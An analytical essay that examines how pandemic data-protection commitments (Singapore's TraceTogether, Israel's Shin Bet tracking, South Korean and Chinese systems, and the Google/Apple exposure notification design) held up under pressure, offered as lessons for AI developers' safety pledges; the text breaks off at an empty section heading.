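# Technology ethics commitments under emergency pressure: the COVID-19 record and what it suggests for AI safety pledges

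## What counts as a commitment, and how to tell whether it held

During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments and companies collected new kinds of information about people's contacts, movements and health. To win cooperation, many of them made promises about what the data was for, who could see it and when they would delete it. Developers of artificial intelligence have since made similar promises about what they will build and what uses they will allow. The pandemic promises are older and have been tested more, so they are a reasonable place to look for what happens to such promises under pressure.

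Singapore's TraceTogether app used Bluetooth to log which other users had been nearby, so that health officials could find the contacts of anyone who fell ill. On 5 June 2020 the minister in charge, Vivian Balakrishnan, told Parliament, "This data is only used for contact tracing" (*TraceTogether Programme*, 2020). On 4 January 2021 Desmond Tan, a minister of state for home affairs, told Parliament that the police could obtain any data, including TraceTogether data, for criminal investigations under the Criminal Procedure Code (CPC) (*Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*, 2021). By then 78 percent of residents were taking part. Balakrishnan admitted the next day, "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC when I spoke earlier" (*Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*, 2021).

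On that account, nobody had decided to break the promise. It was legally unsound from the day he gave it, because the code already covered every kind of data and nothing exempted the app. But once the conflict was known, the government had a choice, and it sided with the police. Balakrishnan argued that in very serious cases it was not reasonable to deny them access to whole classes of data. Whether this was a broken promise, a corrected one or an honest mistake depends on distinctions that also matter for the rest of the subject.

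### Promises, laws and designs

A commitment is a public statement by a government or company that it will or will not do something with a technology, specific enough that an outsider could recognise a breach. *Digital tools for effective contact tracing*, a leaflet from Smart Nation, the Singapore government's digital programme, makes a commitment when it says that personal data would be "used only for contact tracing purposes and to curb the spread of COVID-19", because a single police request would contradict it. The leaflet's statement that "Preserving and upholding privacy remains our key priority" does not count, because almost any conduct is compatible with it.

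Commitments come in three forms, which differ in what keeps the promisor from breaking them. A stated promise, such as a minister's assurance, a privacy policy or a company's published rules, is backed only by words. Balakrishnan's statement of June 2020 was a promise of this kind. It required no legislation, and it failed as soon as someone compared it with a statute.

A statutory limit writes the commitment into law, with penalties or an outside overseer. The Singapore government chose this form after the admission in Parliament. In *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions*, a notice from its digital ministry (MDDI), it promised to pass a law restricting officials' use of the data to contact tracing, except where the police had "a clear and pressing need" for it in investigating a serious offence. Because of that exception, the new commitment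 promised less than the minister's earlier statement, though it would be harder to break.

A technical limit makes the forbidden use of a system impossible, or at least difficult. Singapore also gave out a TraceTogether token, a small device for people without a phone suited to the app. It had no GPS and no internet or cellular connection, and according to MDDI's *Factsheet* (2020) nobody could extract its data unless the user physically handed it in. Outsiders can check a claim like that. *Improving TraceTogether through community engagement*, an account by GovTech, the state's technology agency, describes how four independent specialists examined the token for an hour and agreed that it would do only what its makers intended. But a design blocks only the uses its designers closed off. Although the token made remote tracking impossible, a police officer could still order its owner to produce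 it.

### Kept, revised, overridden, untested

A commitment counts as kept if whoever made it followed it at least once when doing so meant giving something up. It counts as revised if they changed it publicly before acting differently, and as overridden if someone broke it while it was still in force. It is untested if nobody broke it but following it never meant giving anything up.

Distinguishing a revision from an override depends largely on dates, which official texts do not always preserve well. The MDDI factsheet on TraceTogether is dated 8 June 2020, but a note at the bottom records an update on 6 January 2021, the day after Balakrishnan's clarification. The text now reads "Collected data is for contact tracing purposes", without the "only" that still appears in the Smart Nation leaflet. Someone reading the factsheet today would find no promise that the police could have broken. A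 fair comparison uses the wording people saw when they decided whether to join.

The untested category needs more defence, because an unbroken promise looks like good news. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) argues that a high rate of compliance may mean only that states signed treaties that required little of them. The paper was answering scholars of international law who had found that states generally comply with their treaties, with little enforcement, and had concluded that enforcement hardly matters. It imagines a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals harms school orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, and fifteen in a district that has not, and hears roughly the same small number of mistakes in both. She overlooks the possibility that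 her own orchestras may have switched to easier pieces, much as states can choose treaties that are easy to keep.

The board member needs a measure of difficulty. For treaties, Downs and colleagues propose "depth", meaning how far the agreement makes a state depart from what it would have done without one. They model two states that each start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to cut them. As the agreed cut grows, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from complying, so each state must threaten longer retaliation to keep the other from cheating. In their example, a threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, but even a threat to retaliate for ever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

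Those numbers apply only to tariffs. A citizen whose data the police have read cannot retaliate in kind, so enforcement is, if anything, scarcer here. But the same reasoning applies. Judging a commitment requires asking what the promisor would have done without it. A company that promises to avoid a use no customer wants has shown us very little about its reliability.

The other camp also has a point. Downs and colleagues report its view that most non-compliance comes from ambiguous rules, limited capacity and events outside anyone's control, and seldom from deliberate defiance. The minister who forgot about the Criminal Procedure Code fits that description fairly well. But forgetting explains only how the conflict arose, not how the government settled it. How a conflict is settled is the better test of a commitment, because by then everyone knows what keeping it would mean giving up.

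### Limits of purpose and of time

Most of the pandemic promises restricted either what the data could be used for or how long the arrangement would last. The restriction on use is an established principle of data protection called purpose limitation, under which data collected for one purpose may not be used for another. Tschider (2022), in *The Dangers of Expansive Public Health Surveillance*, notes that most privacy laws outside the United States, including the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, restrict secondary uses, especially of health data. She adds that these laws make an exception for the public interest, which many governments relied on during the pandemic to process identifiable health data without consent.

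Function creep is the gradual use of a system for purposes other than the one that justified it. Tschider, reviewing a book by the surveillance scholar David Lyon, gives an example from the border between Thailand and Myanmar, where drones and cameras that had monitored quarantine were later used to look for illegal crossings. The term is mostly an accusation, and Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, observes that hundreds of publications a year use it although nobody had written a paper on what it means. He defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system properly does. The change is imperceptible because each step looks like a small extension of the last, and eventually the system has become something different without anyone having debated the change. The Singapore case does not fit this definition well, because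 the second use did not develop gradually. It was lawful from the start, and the public did not know.

A sunset clause ends a power or system on a set date, or when a set condition is met, unless someone renews it. The advantage is that the power ends if nobody acts, when it would otherwise continue. The drawback is that an automatic end date applies whether or not the emergency is over. In Kentucky, a governor's disaster orders now expire after thirty days unless the legislature extends them. Schwab (2026), in *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers*, thinks this rule is dangerous. He imagines tornadoes and a breached dam, with a part-time legislature that may be unable or unwilling to reconvene within the thirty days, and federal aid that in practice depends on a state declaration being in force.

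Balakrishnan said the government would "most happily and cheerfully" shut TraceTogether down once the pandemic was over. This assurance resembles a sunset clause, but the programme would have continued unless someone acted to end it, and the government would judge when the pandemic had ended.

Even a real sunset clause binds only to the extent that renewal is difficult. Johnson's *Permanent Emergency*, a law-journal post comparing constitutions, describes two ways around such a clause. Israel has kept a state of emergency in force since 1948 by renewing it regularly. France declared a state of emergency after the terrorist attacks of 2015, at first for twelve days, and renewed it for two years. As it was about to expire, Parliament turned several of its powers into ordinary law. The emergency did end on schedule, so anyone who checked only the expiry date would have counted the clause as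 a success.

### The ratchet effect and its critics

A general theory about crises lay behind many of the worries of 2020. In *Crisis and Leviathan*, a history of the growth of the United States government, the economist Robert Higgs argued that national crises wore down the old barriers to that growth and left legacies that outlasted each emergency. Under this ratchet effect, the powers a government takes in a crisis shrink afterwards, but not to their original level.

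Higgs (2009), in *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism*, divides the process into five phases: normality, expansion, maturity, retrenchment and a new normality. He argues that retrenchment happens but stops short, leaving government larger than before the crisis and larger than it would have become on its earlier path. One reason he gives is that an emergency programme acquires an agency to run it, legislators to oversee it and private firms that profit from it, and people fight harder to keep a benefit than to gain one. The organisation can also find a new mission. The War Finance Corporation steered capital to American war industries in the First World War, and after the armistice its managers turned to financing exports. Court rulings from the crisis remain as precedents, and the public gets used to government's larger role.

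The main objection is that many crisis powers do lapse. Posner and Vermeule (2003), in *Accommodating Emergencies*, writing about constitutional law after the attacks of September 2001, complain that the theory doesn't explain what lets powers rise and then keeps them from falling. Where executive power has grown over the long run, they think technological and demographic change is a likelier cause than a string of emergencies, and they point out that individual rights have also expanded over time. The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in Econlib (2014), notes that Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression in the 1930s, yet has one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy. Sweden's example shows that governments can grow without crises, but crises may still have lasting effects.

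COVID-19 produced a counterexample. All fifty American governors used sweeping emergency powers, and Schwab counts fifteen states whose legislatures then cut those powers by statute or constitutional amendment, some of them limiting declarations to as little as ten days. In a sixteenth, Michigan, a court cut them at the legislature's urging. In these states, which together hold about 43 percent of the country's population, governors came out of the crisis with less power than they had going in, the reverse of a ratchet. Schwab, a former general counsel of Pennsylvania, regrets this. His history of the period before 2020 shows emergency powers accumulating over two centuries, which is closer to what Higgs would expect.

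The two sides are partly talking about different things. Higgs's mechanism depends on somebody gaining from the programme's survival. A governor's power to close restaurants has many opponents and few beneficiaries. A database with a staff, a budget and a police force that uses it more closely resembles the War Finance Corporation, because some people benefit from keeping it. If Higgs is right, the tracking systems most likely to outlive the pandemic were those with a second user.

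### When a departure is justified

Departing from a commitment is sometimes right, because a promise made in the first weeks of an emergency may turn out to be a bad rule for circumstances nobody foresaw. Human rights law has the most developed tests for when a departure is justified, because lawyers have long had to decide when an emergency excuses a state from its ordinary obligations.

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a major United Nations treaty, allows limits on many rights even in normal times, on grounds such as public health. Article 4 goes further and lets a state derogate, or temporarily suspend some of its obligations. Under the UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001), a state may derogate only during a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation, and only after officially proclaiming it. The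 measures must be exceptional and temporary, and their duration, area and content must go no further than the situation strictly requires. Even in a genuine emergency, the state must justify each measure separately.

Under the United Nations' *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation of Provisions* (1984), a limitation on rights is necessary only if it answers a pressing public or social need, pursues a legitimate aim, and is proportionate to that aim. The United Nations' *Emergency Measures and COVID-19* (2020) explains proportionality for the pandemic: a measure must be capable of achieving its protective purpose and must be the least intrusive of the options that might. The state carries the burden of proof. A derogation must end in the shortest time needed to overcome the emergency, after which the state restores all rights in full. The *Siracusa Principles* also contain an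 earlier form of purpose limitation, since they forbid using a limitation for any purpose other than the one prescribed.

These tests concern interference with rights, which a broken promise does not always involve, but they are still useful for judging one. Applying them to Singapore would mean asking whether a murder inquiry needed proximity data when, as Balakrishnan pointed out, the police could already obtain phone and banking records. The tests leave out the fact that people installed the app partly because of the assurance. A government that meets every test of necessity may still owe something to those who relied on its word, and it should at least tell them before it acts.

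States often adopt emergency measures without formally declaring an emergency, which leaves no obvious date for the emergency to end. The International Law Association's human rights committee examined three decades of state practice and found governments adopting these measures in increasingly varied contexts, with or without a formal declaration.

### The selection problem

Journalists are more likely to report that police have read health data than that a ministry deleted a database on time. This selection problem makes compliance look worse than it is in any tally of kept and broken promises. Downs and his co-authors identified a selection problem that makes compliance look better than it is, because those making promises prefer easy ones. There is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

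*Short- and Long-Term Predicted and Witnessed Consequences of Digital Surveillance* (Donelle, 2024) reviewed 147 peer-reviewed publications and 79 other documents, covering 90 countries and regions, and found that function creep was a recurring worry. But it included only work published by the end of 2020, and just 24 of the peer-reviewed items were empirical studies, compared with 39 commentaries and 39 reviews. The review is therefore good evidence of what people feared in the first year, but weak evidence of what governments later did with the data.

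Secret misuse also goes uncounted, so a lack of reported violations can mean either that the commitment held or that violations were hidden. Singapore's record is unusually informative because a member of Parliament asked for a number. The home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, answered in *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data* that the police had requested the data once, for a murder in May 2020. The figure is not independent, since he was the minister responsible for the police. Even so, a count of requests is better evidence than a lack of news reports, and a count of refusals would be better still.

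## Early 2020: compulsory tracking in Israel, South Korea and China

Singapore had to persuade people to install TraceTogether, partly through the minister's assurance, but Israel, South Korea and China each set up tracking in early 2020 that did not depend on consent. Israel and South Korea used records that phone companies and other firms already held, and Chinese authorities made their apps a condition of boarding a train. A government that can take data without consent has less reason to make promises about it. The limits on these systems came mostly from law, and how well those limits worked depended on who could enforce them.

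### Israel's phone-location tool

The Shin Bet, or Israel Security Agency, is Israel's domestic security service. It collects the metadata of all communications that pass through the country's licensed phone and internet companies. The surveillance policy website about:intel calls this system "the Tool". Metadata show who contacted whom, when, and roughly where the phones were, but not what anyone said.

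A 2002 statute limited the Shin Bet to security work such as preventing terrorism and espionage. Section 7(b)(6) let the government add other tasks, but only to protect "essential national security interests of the State", and only if a subcommittee of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, agreed. According to *Expanding the Authority of the Shin Bet* (2024), published by the Association for Civil Rights in Israel, governments had already used this provision to give the agency four further functions since 2004 without amending the law.

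On 15 March 2020 the Israeli government authorised the Shin Bet, its internal security agency, to trace infections. The Supreme Court of Israel's *Ben Meir v. Prime Minister* (2020) describes the process, which neither patients nor their contacts could refuse. The health ministry sent the agency each patient's name, identity number, phone number and date of diagnosis. The agency reconstructed the patient's movements over the previous 14 days and identified everyone who had been near the patient for more than 15 minutes. The ministry then texted those people to tell them to isolate at home for 14 days.

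Israel's government first authorised the tracking through emergency regulations, before the Knesset had formed the committees that would oversee them. On 19 March the Supreme Court ordered the tracking to stop at noon on 24 March unless those committees existed. The court set this condition in the first weeks of the outbreak, when losing the tool would have mattered most, and the Knesset met it by starting to form the committees on the 24th. A related power let police check whether a quarantined person's phone was at the right address. It lapsed in April, after a Knesset committee had debated the government's bill several times and the government had shelved it.

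On 26 April the court ruled that "national security" could cover an epidemic if the danger was severe and imminent, and found that it had been both when the government acted. But the argument for bypassing parliament was that there was no time to legislate, and that argument becomes weaker with each renewal. To continue the tracking after 30 April, the government would have to take steps to put it into a temporary law. The judges also made an exception for journalists, whose sources the tool could expose. The agency could trace an infected journalist only with consent. Journalists who refused would be given an ordinary interview and asked to warn their sources themselves.

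The government kept renewing its decision into June while it discussed a bill, then dropped the bill and let the tracking lapse when infections fell. Infections rose again within weeks, and on 20 July the Knesset voted 48 to 23 for a law that allowed tracking within limits. The government could authorize it for at most 21 days at a time, and only if it was convinced that no suitable alternative existed. A Knesset committee had to approve at least every second declaration. The law also set rules for deleting the data and penalties for disclosing it, and barred the agency from helping to enforce quarantine. It was to expire after six months.

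### How accurate it was

The best figures come from the State Comptroller of Israel's 2020 audit, *Use of Security Service's Tech Capability to Assist with Epidemiological Studies*. By 3 August the agency had flagged 499,577 contacts of the 43,250 patients it examined. About 3.5 percent of those contacts (17,719) tested positive, compared with about 24 percent of the contacts identified by interviewers who asked patients whom they had met.

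The agency later reported that the hit rate had improved to 4.6 percent. The health ministry, which excluded relatives and duplicates, put it at 7.3 percent for the second period of tracking. Even with a low hit rate, false alarms may be worth tolerating if a tool finds people whom nobody else would. The comptroller credited the agency with identifying almost 30 percent of confirmed patients, though some of them might have been found through interviews anyway.

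People whom the tool wrongly flagged had to stay at home for up to two weeks. The Supreme Court of Israel's *בג"ץ 6732/20* (2021), its second major ruling on the programme, cites figures given to a Knesset committee in February 2021: more than half of those flagged had appealed, and about two thirds of the appeals had succeeded, so the ministry was withdrawing at least a third of its orders. Deputy President Hanan Melcer wrote that the errors had sent tens of thousands of people into needless isolation, partly because the agency was using the tool in conditions it was not made for. Locating a suspect requires less precision than contact tracing, which depends on whether two people were in the same room or on opposite sides of a wall.

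The comptroller's findings on privacy were more favorable. The agency kept the data on separate servers, let only a few dozen staff see what the ministry sent, and deleted it after seven days (later fourteen). The auditors still found four incidents in which the agency had broken its rules in ways that could affect privacy.

### An expiry date that did not hold

The July law was due to expire on 20 January 2021. The government's bill had proposed three months with one possible extension. The Knesset instead adopted its committee legal adviser's proposal of six months with no extension, intended to make the government introduce and defend a new bill.

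Then the Knesset failed to pass a budget and dissolved on 23 December. Under one of Israel's Basic Laws, which serve as its constitution, any law due to expire soon after a dissolution stays in force until three months into the next Knesset. The tracking law therefore ran until 6 July 2021, nearly double its intended life. The attorney general and the Knesset committee both thought the government should bring a new bill anyway, but it declined, saying it could not legislate in an election season. An unrelated rule thus extended the power without a vote, whereas the worry about Kentucky's thirty-day rule was that a power might end while the emergency continued.

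By this time the government had declared the tool necessary 12 times in a row, always for all patients. Over those months, the number of trained interviewers had grown from about 1,000 to about 3,000, and 3.6 million people had received at least one vaccine dose. From October 2020, the government's own privacy authority advised against using the tool on every patient.

The Shin Bet also wanted to do less. In December its deputy head proposed that, after a further period of full use, the agency should normally trace only people who gave interviewers an implausible number of contacts, and return to full tracing only if new cases exceeded 4,000 a day. This doesn't fit well with Higgs's account of crisis programmes, in which the agency that runs a programme fights to keep it. The Shin Bet may have been reluctant because, according to the comptroller's audit, the work had disrupted one of its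 departments and exposed some of its capabilities. The pressure to continue came from the health ministry, which got the results without the disruption or exposure.

The government pointed out that interviews began three to seven hours after a diagnosis, could last up to twelve hours, and depended on the patient's memory and goodwill. It also argued that if the agency traced only people who refused to talk, the public would see the tracing as enforcement by a security service, which the law forbade.

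The court ruled on 1 March 2021. Six of the seven judges formed the majority, according to *The legality of using surveillance technology*, a summary by Israel's mission in Geneva. They left the law in place but faulted how ministers had used it. The government had never said which numbers would lead it to narrow or stop the tracking, so neither the Knesset nor a court could check its judgment. From 14 March the government could track only patients who did not cooperate with an interview or who reported no contacts. The lawyers Ravia and Hammer (2021) report in *Israeli High Court Orders Gov’t to Minimize Cellular Network-Based Tracking* that the Knesset then ended the programme. In late November 2021 the government revived it by emergency regulation for the Omicron variant, then dropped it within days.

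Israel's limits therefore had a mixed record. The Supreme Court had the power to enforce them and did so because civil rights groups kept suing, and officials obeyed its orders. The condition that no suitable alternative exist restrained the government much less on its own, because for seven months the ministers who had to apply it also wanted the tool. By the time the court enforced that condition, vaccination had made it easier to obey.

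### The texts at Al-Aqsa

In May 2021 Palestinian protesters clashed with Israeli police at the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem. The Shin Bet used its phone-tracking technology to find people who had been in the area, and sent hundreds of them a text in Arabic telling them they had been identified as taking part in violence at the mosque. It added, "We will hold you accountable." Majd Ramlawi, then 19, was serving coffee nearby when he received it. In *Police seize on COVID-19 tech to expand global surveillance*, a 2022 Associated Press investigation, Burke, Federman and colleagues report that many recipients said they only lived or worked in the neighbourhood. Jewish Israelis in the area are not known to have received the text, according to Federman (2023), in *Israeli security agency defends use of threatening messages*.

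ACRI objected immediately. It argued that the agency held its database to prevent security offences and had no authority to use it to frighten people; if the agency had evidence against someone, it could investigate or arrest them. The agency admitted mistakes in the wording and the choice of recipients but maintained that sending such texts was legitimate. Attorney General Avichai Mandelblit agreed in February 2022, on his last day in office. The Times of Israel's *Attorney general defends use of surveillance tech against Palestinian protesters* reports that he considered the technology a legitimate security tool, said the agency had revised its procedures, and declined to intervene further.

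ACRI and Adalah, a legal centre for Israel's Arab minority, petitioned the Supreme Court that August. The state replied that the messages fell within the agency's power to question suspects and conduct investigations to prevent threats. The agency told the court that the tool was "proportionate, balanced and most reasonable". According to ACRI's *Threatening Messages from the Shin Bet to Arab Citizens and Residents* (2024), the judges suggested at a hearing in March 2024 that the petitioners withdraw, because the State Attorney had given assurances that lessons had been learned. The judges dismissed the petition on 2 April without issuing the binding order the petitioners had wanted.

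The agency had the technology before 2020 and had used it against militants, so Burke and her colleagues are only partly right to present the texts as pandemic technology put to another use. The texts were closer to the agency's normal work than contact tracing was. They are also hard to call a breach of the tracing law, because ACRI's complaint concerned the agency's general database and did not allege that anyone had used patients' records. During the pandemic, however, the public learned how much the agency collected. In May 2022 ACRI petitioned against the section of the 2002 statute that permits the collection, saying that contact tracing had exposed the programme.

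The agency's access to communications data is still disputed. ACRI's *The Shin Bet is Surveilling Journalists and Their Sources* (2026) cites a Channel 12 News report of 10 July 2026 that the agency uses such data to monitor journalists, particularly those critical of the government. ACRI has demanded that the agency stop. The Supreme Court's 2020 protection for journalists applied only to contact tracing.

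### South Korea: harm within the rules

South Korea already had a tracing law when COVID-19 arrived. In 2015 an outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) infected 186 people there and killed 38, and the government angered the public by at first refusing to name the affected hospitals. Later that year the National Assembly amended the Infectious Disease Control and Prevention Act. Health officials could now demand a patient's card transactions, medical records and camera footage, and get phone locations through the police, all without a warrant. During a serious outbreak, they also had to publish where patients had been. But the act forbade them to use the data for anything else and required them to destroy it once the work was done.

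In the Israeli ruling of 2021, Justice Daphne Barak-Erez named South Korea as the other prominent example of tracking without consent, with South Korean officials combining phone data, card use and facial recognition software to map patients' movements.

South Korea's privacy problems came from the legal duty to publish patients' movements. In early 2020 local governments sent out alerts giving a patient's age, sex and movements, sometimes almost hour by hour. The alerts left out names, but neighbours and strangers online could often identify the patients. People speculated about affairs and shunned restaurants that patients had visited. On 9 March the National Human Rights Commission, a state watchdog, warned that officials were publishing more than disease control required. Within days the disease control agency told local governments to leave out home addresses and, as a rule, the names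 of workplaces. Later guidance called for routes to be taken down after 14 days, and in September the National Assembly amended the act to exclude patients' age and sex from the disclosures.

In May 2020, a COVID-19 cluster began in nightclubs in Itaewon, a district of Seoul. Some of the clubs were gay venues. Officials obtained from phone companies a list of more than 10,000 people whose phones had connected to nearby masts. Many of those people had reason to fear being publicly identified if they came forward. That fear could discourage testing, so Seoul began offering anonymous tests. In April 2024, the Constitutional Court ruled on a challenge brought by a man on the list and upheld the power to collect such data.

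None of this broke the act. Purpose limitation did not protect patients, because publishing their routes was one of the permitted purposes. The remedy was to publish less, which the government did fairly quickly after the commission objected. Deletion was only partly effective, since a city could remove a route from its website but not from the forums that had copied it. The act requires the underlying records to be destroyed when the tracing work ends but sets no date, which leaves the timing largely to the health authorities. The ban on other uses is best classed as untested, since South Korea had no prominent police request like Singapore's.

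### China's health codes

China's tracking system also enforced restrictions on movement. People had to install an app that used telecommunications data and test results to assign each of them a green, yellow or red QR code. According to Burke and her colleagues, passengers needed a green code to board a domestic flight or a train, and shoppers in some cities needed one to enter a supermarket. Close contact with a case, or a local quarantine order, turned the code red, and its holder had to stay at home. Cities and provinces ran their own versions, so local officials controlled the colours.

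From the start, China's written rules barred anyone from using personal information collected for epidemic control for other purposes. The Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator, set this limit in a February 2020 notice. The Personal Information Protection Law, in force from November 2021, added a general rule of purpose limitation that also binds state bodies. Officials of the same state that ran the health codes were responsible for enforcing these rules.

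In June 2022, customers of several rural banks in Henan province, who had been locked out of their accounts for months, planned a protest in the provincial capital, Zhengzhou. One of them, Xu Zhihao, had tested negative in Tianjin before travelling, but his health code turned red when he scanned in at Zhengzhou station. Police took him to a basement to quarantine, where three other customers joined him. A government inquiry found that 1,317 people had received red codes in this way. According to the city, 871 of them were not in Zhengzhou and had scanned a code that someone sent them. Officials had chosen who would get a red code, and they could not have based the choice on infection risk.

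This was a plain override. After a national outcry, the city's disciplinary authorities announced on 22 June that they had punished five officials. The most senior was Feng Xianbin of the city's political and legal affairs commission, which oversees the police and courts. He lost his posts, and the others received lesser sanctions. The National Health Commission said officials must never change codes for reasons unrelated to the epidemic.

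The punishments show that the limit had some force, but they came only after the customers had made the affair a national scandal. Someone targeted alone had much less chance of such a result. Yang Jiahao, a former wealth manager in Guangzhou, had a ticket to Beijing that September to lodge complaints with the central government. Health authorities then reported a case less than a kilometre from where he had eaten dinner. He told the Associated Press that his code should have turned yellow under the city's rules. It turned red although he had tested negative, and a paper seal was put on his door. The city's police and disease control centre did not answer the reporters' questions. His account rests largely on his own word, a common weakness in evidence about a system that only its operators can inspect.

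China abandoned most of its controls in December 2022. The government shut down the national travel code, which had recorded the places a phone had visited, and the state-owned phone companies said they would delete its data. The local codes, which mattered more, were phased out more slowly. Beijing restaurants and offices were still asking for them that month. In March 2023 the city of Wuxi said it had destroyed more than a billion items of personal data from the epidemic, with auditors and a notary present. Other places found new uses for the technology. Shanghai's code, for example, became a general pass for public services.

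Wuxi's deletion is the most concrete on record, but it covered only the data Wuxi held, and a city cannot delete copies held elsewhere. By 2022 the provinces had begun to share data. Procurement documents show that in February of that year, police in Heilongjiang province sought to upgrade their local health code so that they could search the test results of anyone in China in real time. A company with a state-owned parent received the no-bid contract to connect the app to a national database run by China's cabinet.

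## April 2020 to 2021: privacy promises built into phone software

In Israel, South Korea and China, the state held the tracking data or could demand it, and most of the limits were rules for officials. In spring 2020 a group of European cryptographers and engineers proposed software that would never give any authority a record of who had met whom, so that no police force or later government could use such a record for another purpose. Google and Apple adapted the idea and built it into the operating systems of nearly all smartphones, which made it the most widely used technical limit of the pandemic.

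### Where to keep the contact records

Most of the European apps relied on Bluetooth, a short-range radio. Each phone broadcast a number that changed often and stored the numbers it received from nearby phones. When someone tested positive, the system had to warn the people whose phones had been near theirs. Engineers disagreed about who should generate the numbers and who should look for matches.

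In a centralised design, a server run by the health authority assigns each user a permanent pseudonym and derives from it the temporary numbers that the phone broadcasts. A user who tests positive uploads the numbers her phone received from others, and the server turns those back into pseudonyms and alerts the users they belong to. Pan-European Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing (PEPP-PT), a German-led project, worked this way, and so did Singapore's TraceTogether. *SpreadMeNot* (2020), a paper proposing another protocol, objects that anyone holding the server's keys could track every registered user, healthy or ill. France's app, StopCovid, used ROBERT, a variant of the centralised design in which phones regularly check with the server whether their owners are at risk.

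The first app from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) was also centralised. Ian Levy, then technical director of the National Cyber Security Centre (part of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ), described how it worked in *High level privacy and security design for NHS COVID-19 Contact Tracing App* (Levy, 2020). The server gave each installed app a permanent random ID. Each day the phone encrypted this ID differently and broadcast the result, which other phones could store but only the server could decrypt. A user who felt ill could choose to upload up to 28 days of encounters. The server then recovered the ID behind each encounter, along with the encounter's time, length and signal strength.

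Levy acknowledged that these uploads would build a graph of who had been near whom. He thought nobody could identify people from it, because the only other label on each ID was a postal district covering several thousand properties. He wrote that the risk would come if someone later added more data. Function creep starts this way, and nothing in the design prevented someone from adding that data.

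Levy said he was not arguing for either model, but his list of what Britain would lose without a central server is the best case for having one. The NHS wanted people to report symptoms without waiting for a test, which could get their contacts into isolation days earlier. But self-reporting invites abuse. Someone with a cheap computer and a decent antenna could collect the numbers that phones broadcast around a hospital, report symptoms, and send much of the staff home. A central server could spot such a pattern and hold back the alerts. Without one, Levy saw no way to manage false reports except to require a confirmed test.

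Several members of PEPP-PT formed a separate group to develop a decentralised alternative, Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing (DP-3T), according to *Demystifying COVID-19 digital contact tracing* (2020), a survey of the competing systems. In DP-3T, each phone generates its own numbers, and a user who tests positive uploads the ones her phone sent, not the ones it received. The server passes these to every phone, which compares them with the numbers it has stored, so the server receives no record of encounters. Troncoso, Payer and colleagues (2020) explain in *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing* that the purpose is to ensure the server cannot "be coerced or subpoenaed to make other data available", because it has no other data. They also expected the system to dismantle itself, since phones and server delete everything after 14 days and uploads would stop when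 the epidemic ended.

The disagreement became public on 19 April 2020, when scientists from more than 25 countries signed the *Joint Statement on Contact Tracing* (2020). They warned that some apps could become, through "mission creep" (also called function creep), tools for surveilling whole societies. Their main worry was the "social graph", the record of whom each person had physically met, and they wanted governments to reject "without further discussion" any system from which someone could reconstruct it. They wanted privacy to come from the system's design, not from trust in whoever ran it. The South China Morning Post's *European scientists warn coronavirus contact tracing apps could result in mission creep* reported the criticism that PEPP-PT was too centralised. On 29 April, 177 British security and privacy experts wrote to their government about the NHS app, according to the Business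 & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK* (2020).

The cryptographer Serge Vaudenay disagreed, arguing in an analysis discussed in *Privacy-Preserving Contact Tracing* (2020) that decentralisation opens new lines of attack. DP-3T protects healthy users but sacrifices some of infected users' privacy, because it publishes data from their phones to everybody. A neighbour who logs when and where he received each number can later work out which came from someone with the virus. Troncoso and her colleagues conceded that a technically skilled user could do this under either design, and that central matching at least hides when the contact happened.

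South Korea's experience gives this objection some weight, because neighbours and strangers online identified patients there. But a neighbour has to be nearby with a modified app or special equipment and learns about only a few people, whereas the operator of a central server can assemble the graph for a whole country from data it already has. The central server is clearly the larger danger for a government worried about what later governments might do.

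### How the Google and Apple system worked

On 10 April 2020, Google and Apple announced a joint system to warn people who had been near someone later found to be infected. They first called it contact tracing and soon renamed it exposure notification. The system closely resembles DP-3T. Google's *Exposure Notification Cryptography Specification* (2020) sets out its cryptographic steps.

Every 24 hours the phone generates a random 16-byte key, unrelated to the previous day's key or to anything about the owner. It keeps the last 14. The system divides time into numbered ten-minute intervals, 144 to a day. To produce an identifier to broadcast, the phone derives a second key from the day's key and uses it to encrypt the number of the current interval:

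identifier = AES(key derived from the day's key, interval number)

AES is a standard encryption method whose output looks random, so someone who records two identifiers from the same phone cannot link them without the day's key. The phone broadcasts its identifier over Bluetooth and stores the identifiers it receives. According to Google's *Exposure Notification Bluetooth Specification*, the identifier changes about every 15 minutes, at the same moment as the phone's Bluetooth address, so that no one can use either one to track a change in the other.

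The keys stayed on the phone unless its owner tested positive and chose to upload up to 14 of them. In the United States, the health authority first sent the owner a code to prove the result. *Automated Exposure Notification for COVID-19* (Rivest, Schiefelbein and colleagues, 2023) explains that one server checked the code and a different one stored the keys, so that neither could connect a name to a key. It is the final report of a Massachusetts Institute of Technology project that had helped to develop this kind of system.

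Every participating phone regularly downloads the new keys. From each key it recomputes the 144 identifiers that the infected person's phone could have broadcast that day, and checks whether it received any of them. A match counts only if the times agree to within two hours, which makes it harder for someone to record identifiers and replay them later. The phone then estimates the risk from the contact's length and the signal's strength, and shows a warning if the result passes the health authority's threshold.

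If one user tests positive and uploads all 14 keys, every other phone must check 14 × 144 = 2,016 identifiers. The keys take up only 14 × 16 = 224 bytes, whereas a list of the identifiers would take up 32,256 bytes. For a thousand new patients, each phone downloads about 0.2 megabytes of keys instead of about 32 megabytes of identifiers. Rivest and colleagues say the companies chose a one-day key so that the system could cope with up to a million cases in a region at once. This choice somewhat reduces infected users' privacy, because anyone who has a day's key can link all the identifiers that the phone broadcast that day.

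### What the design ruled out

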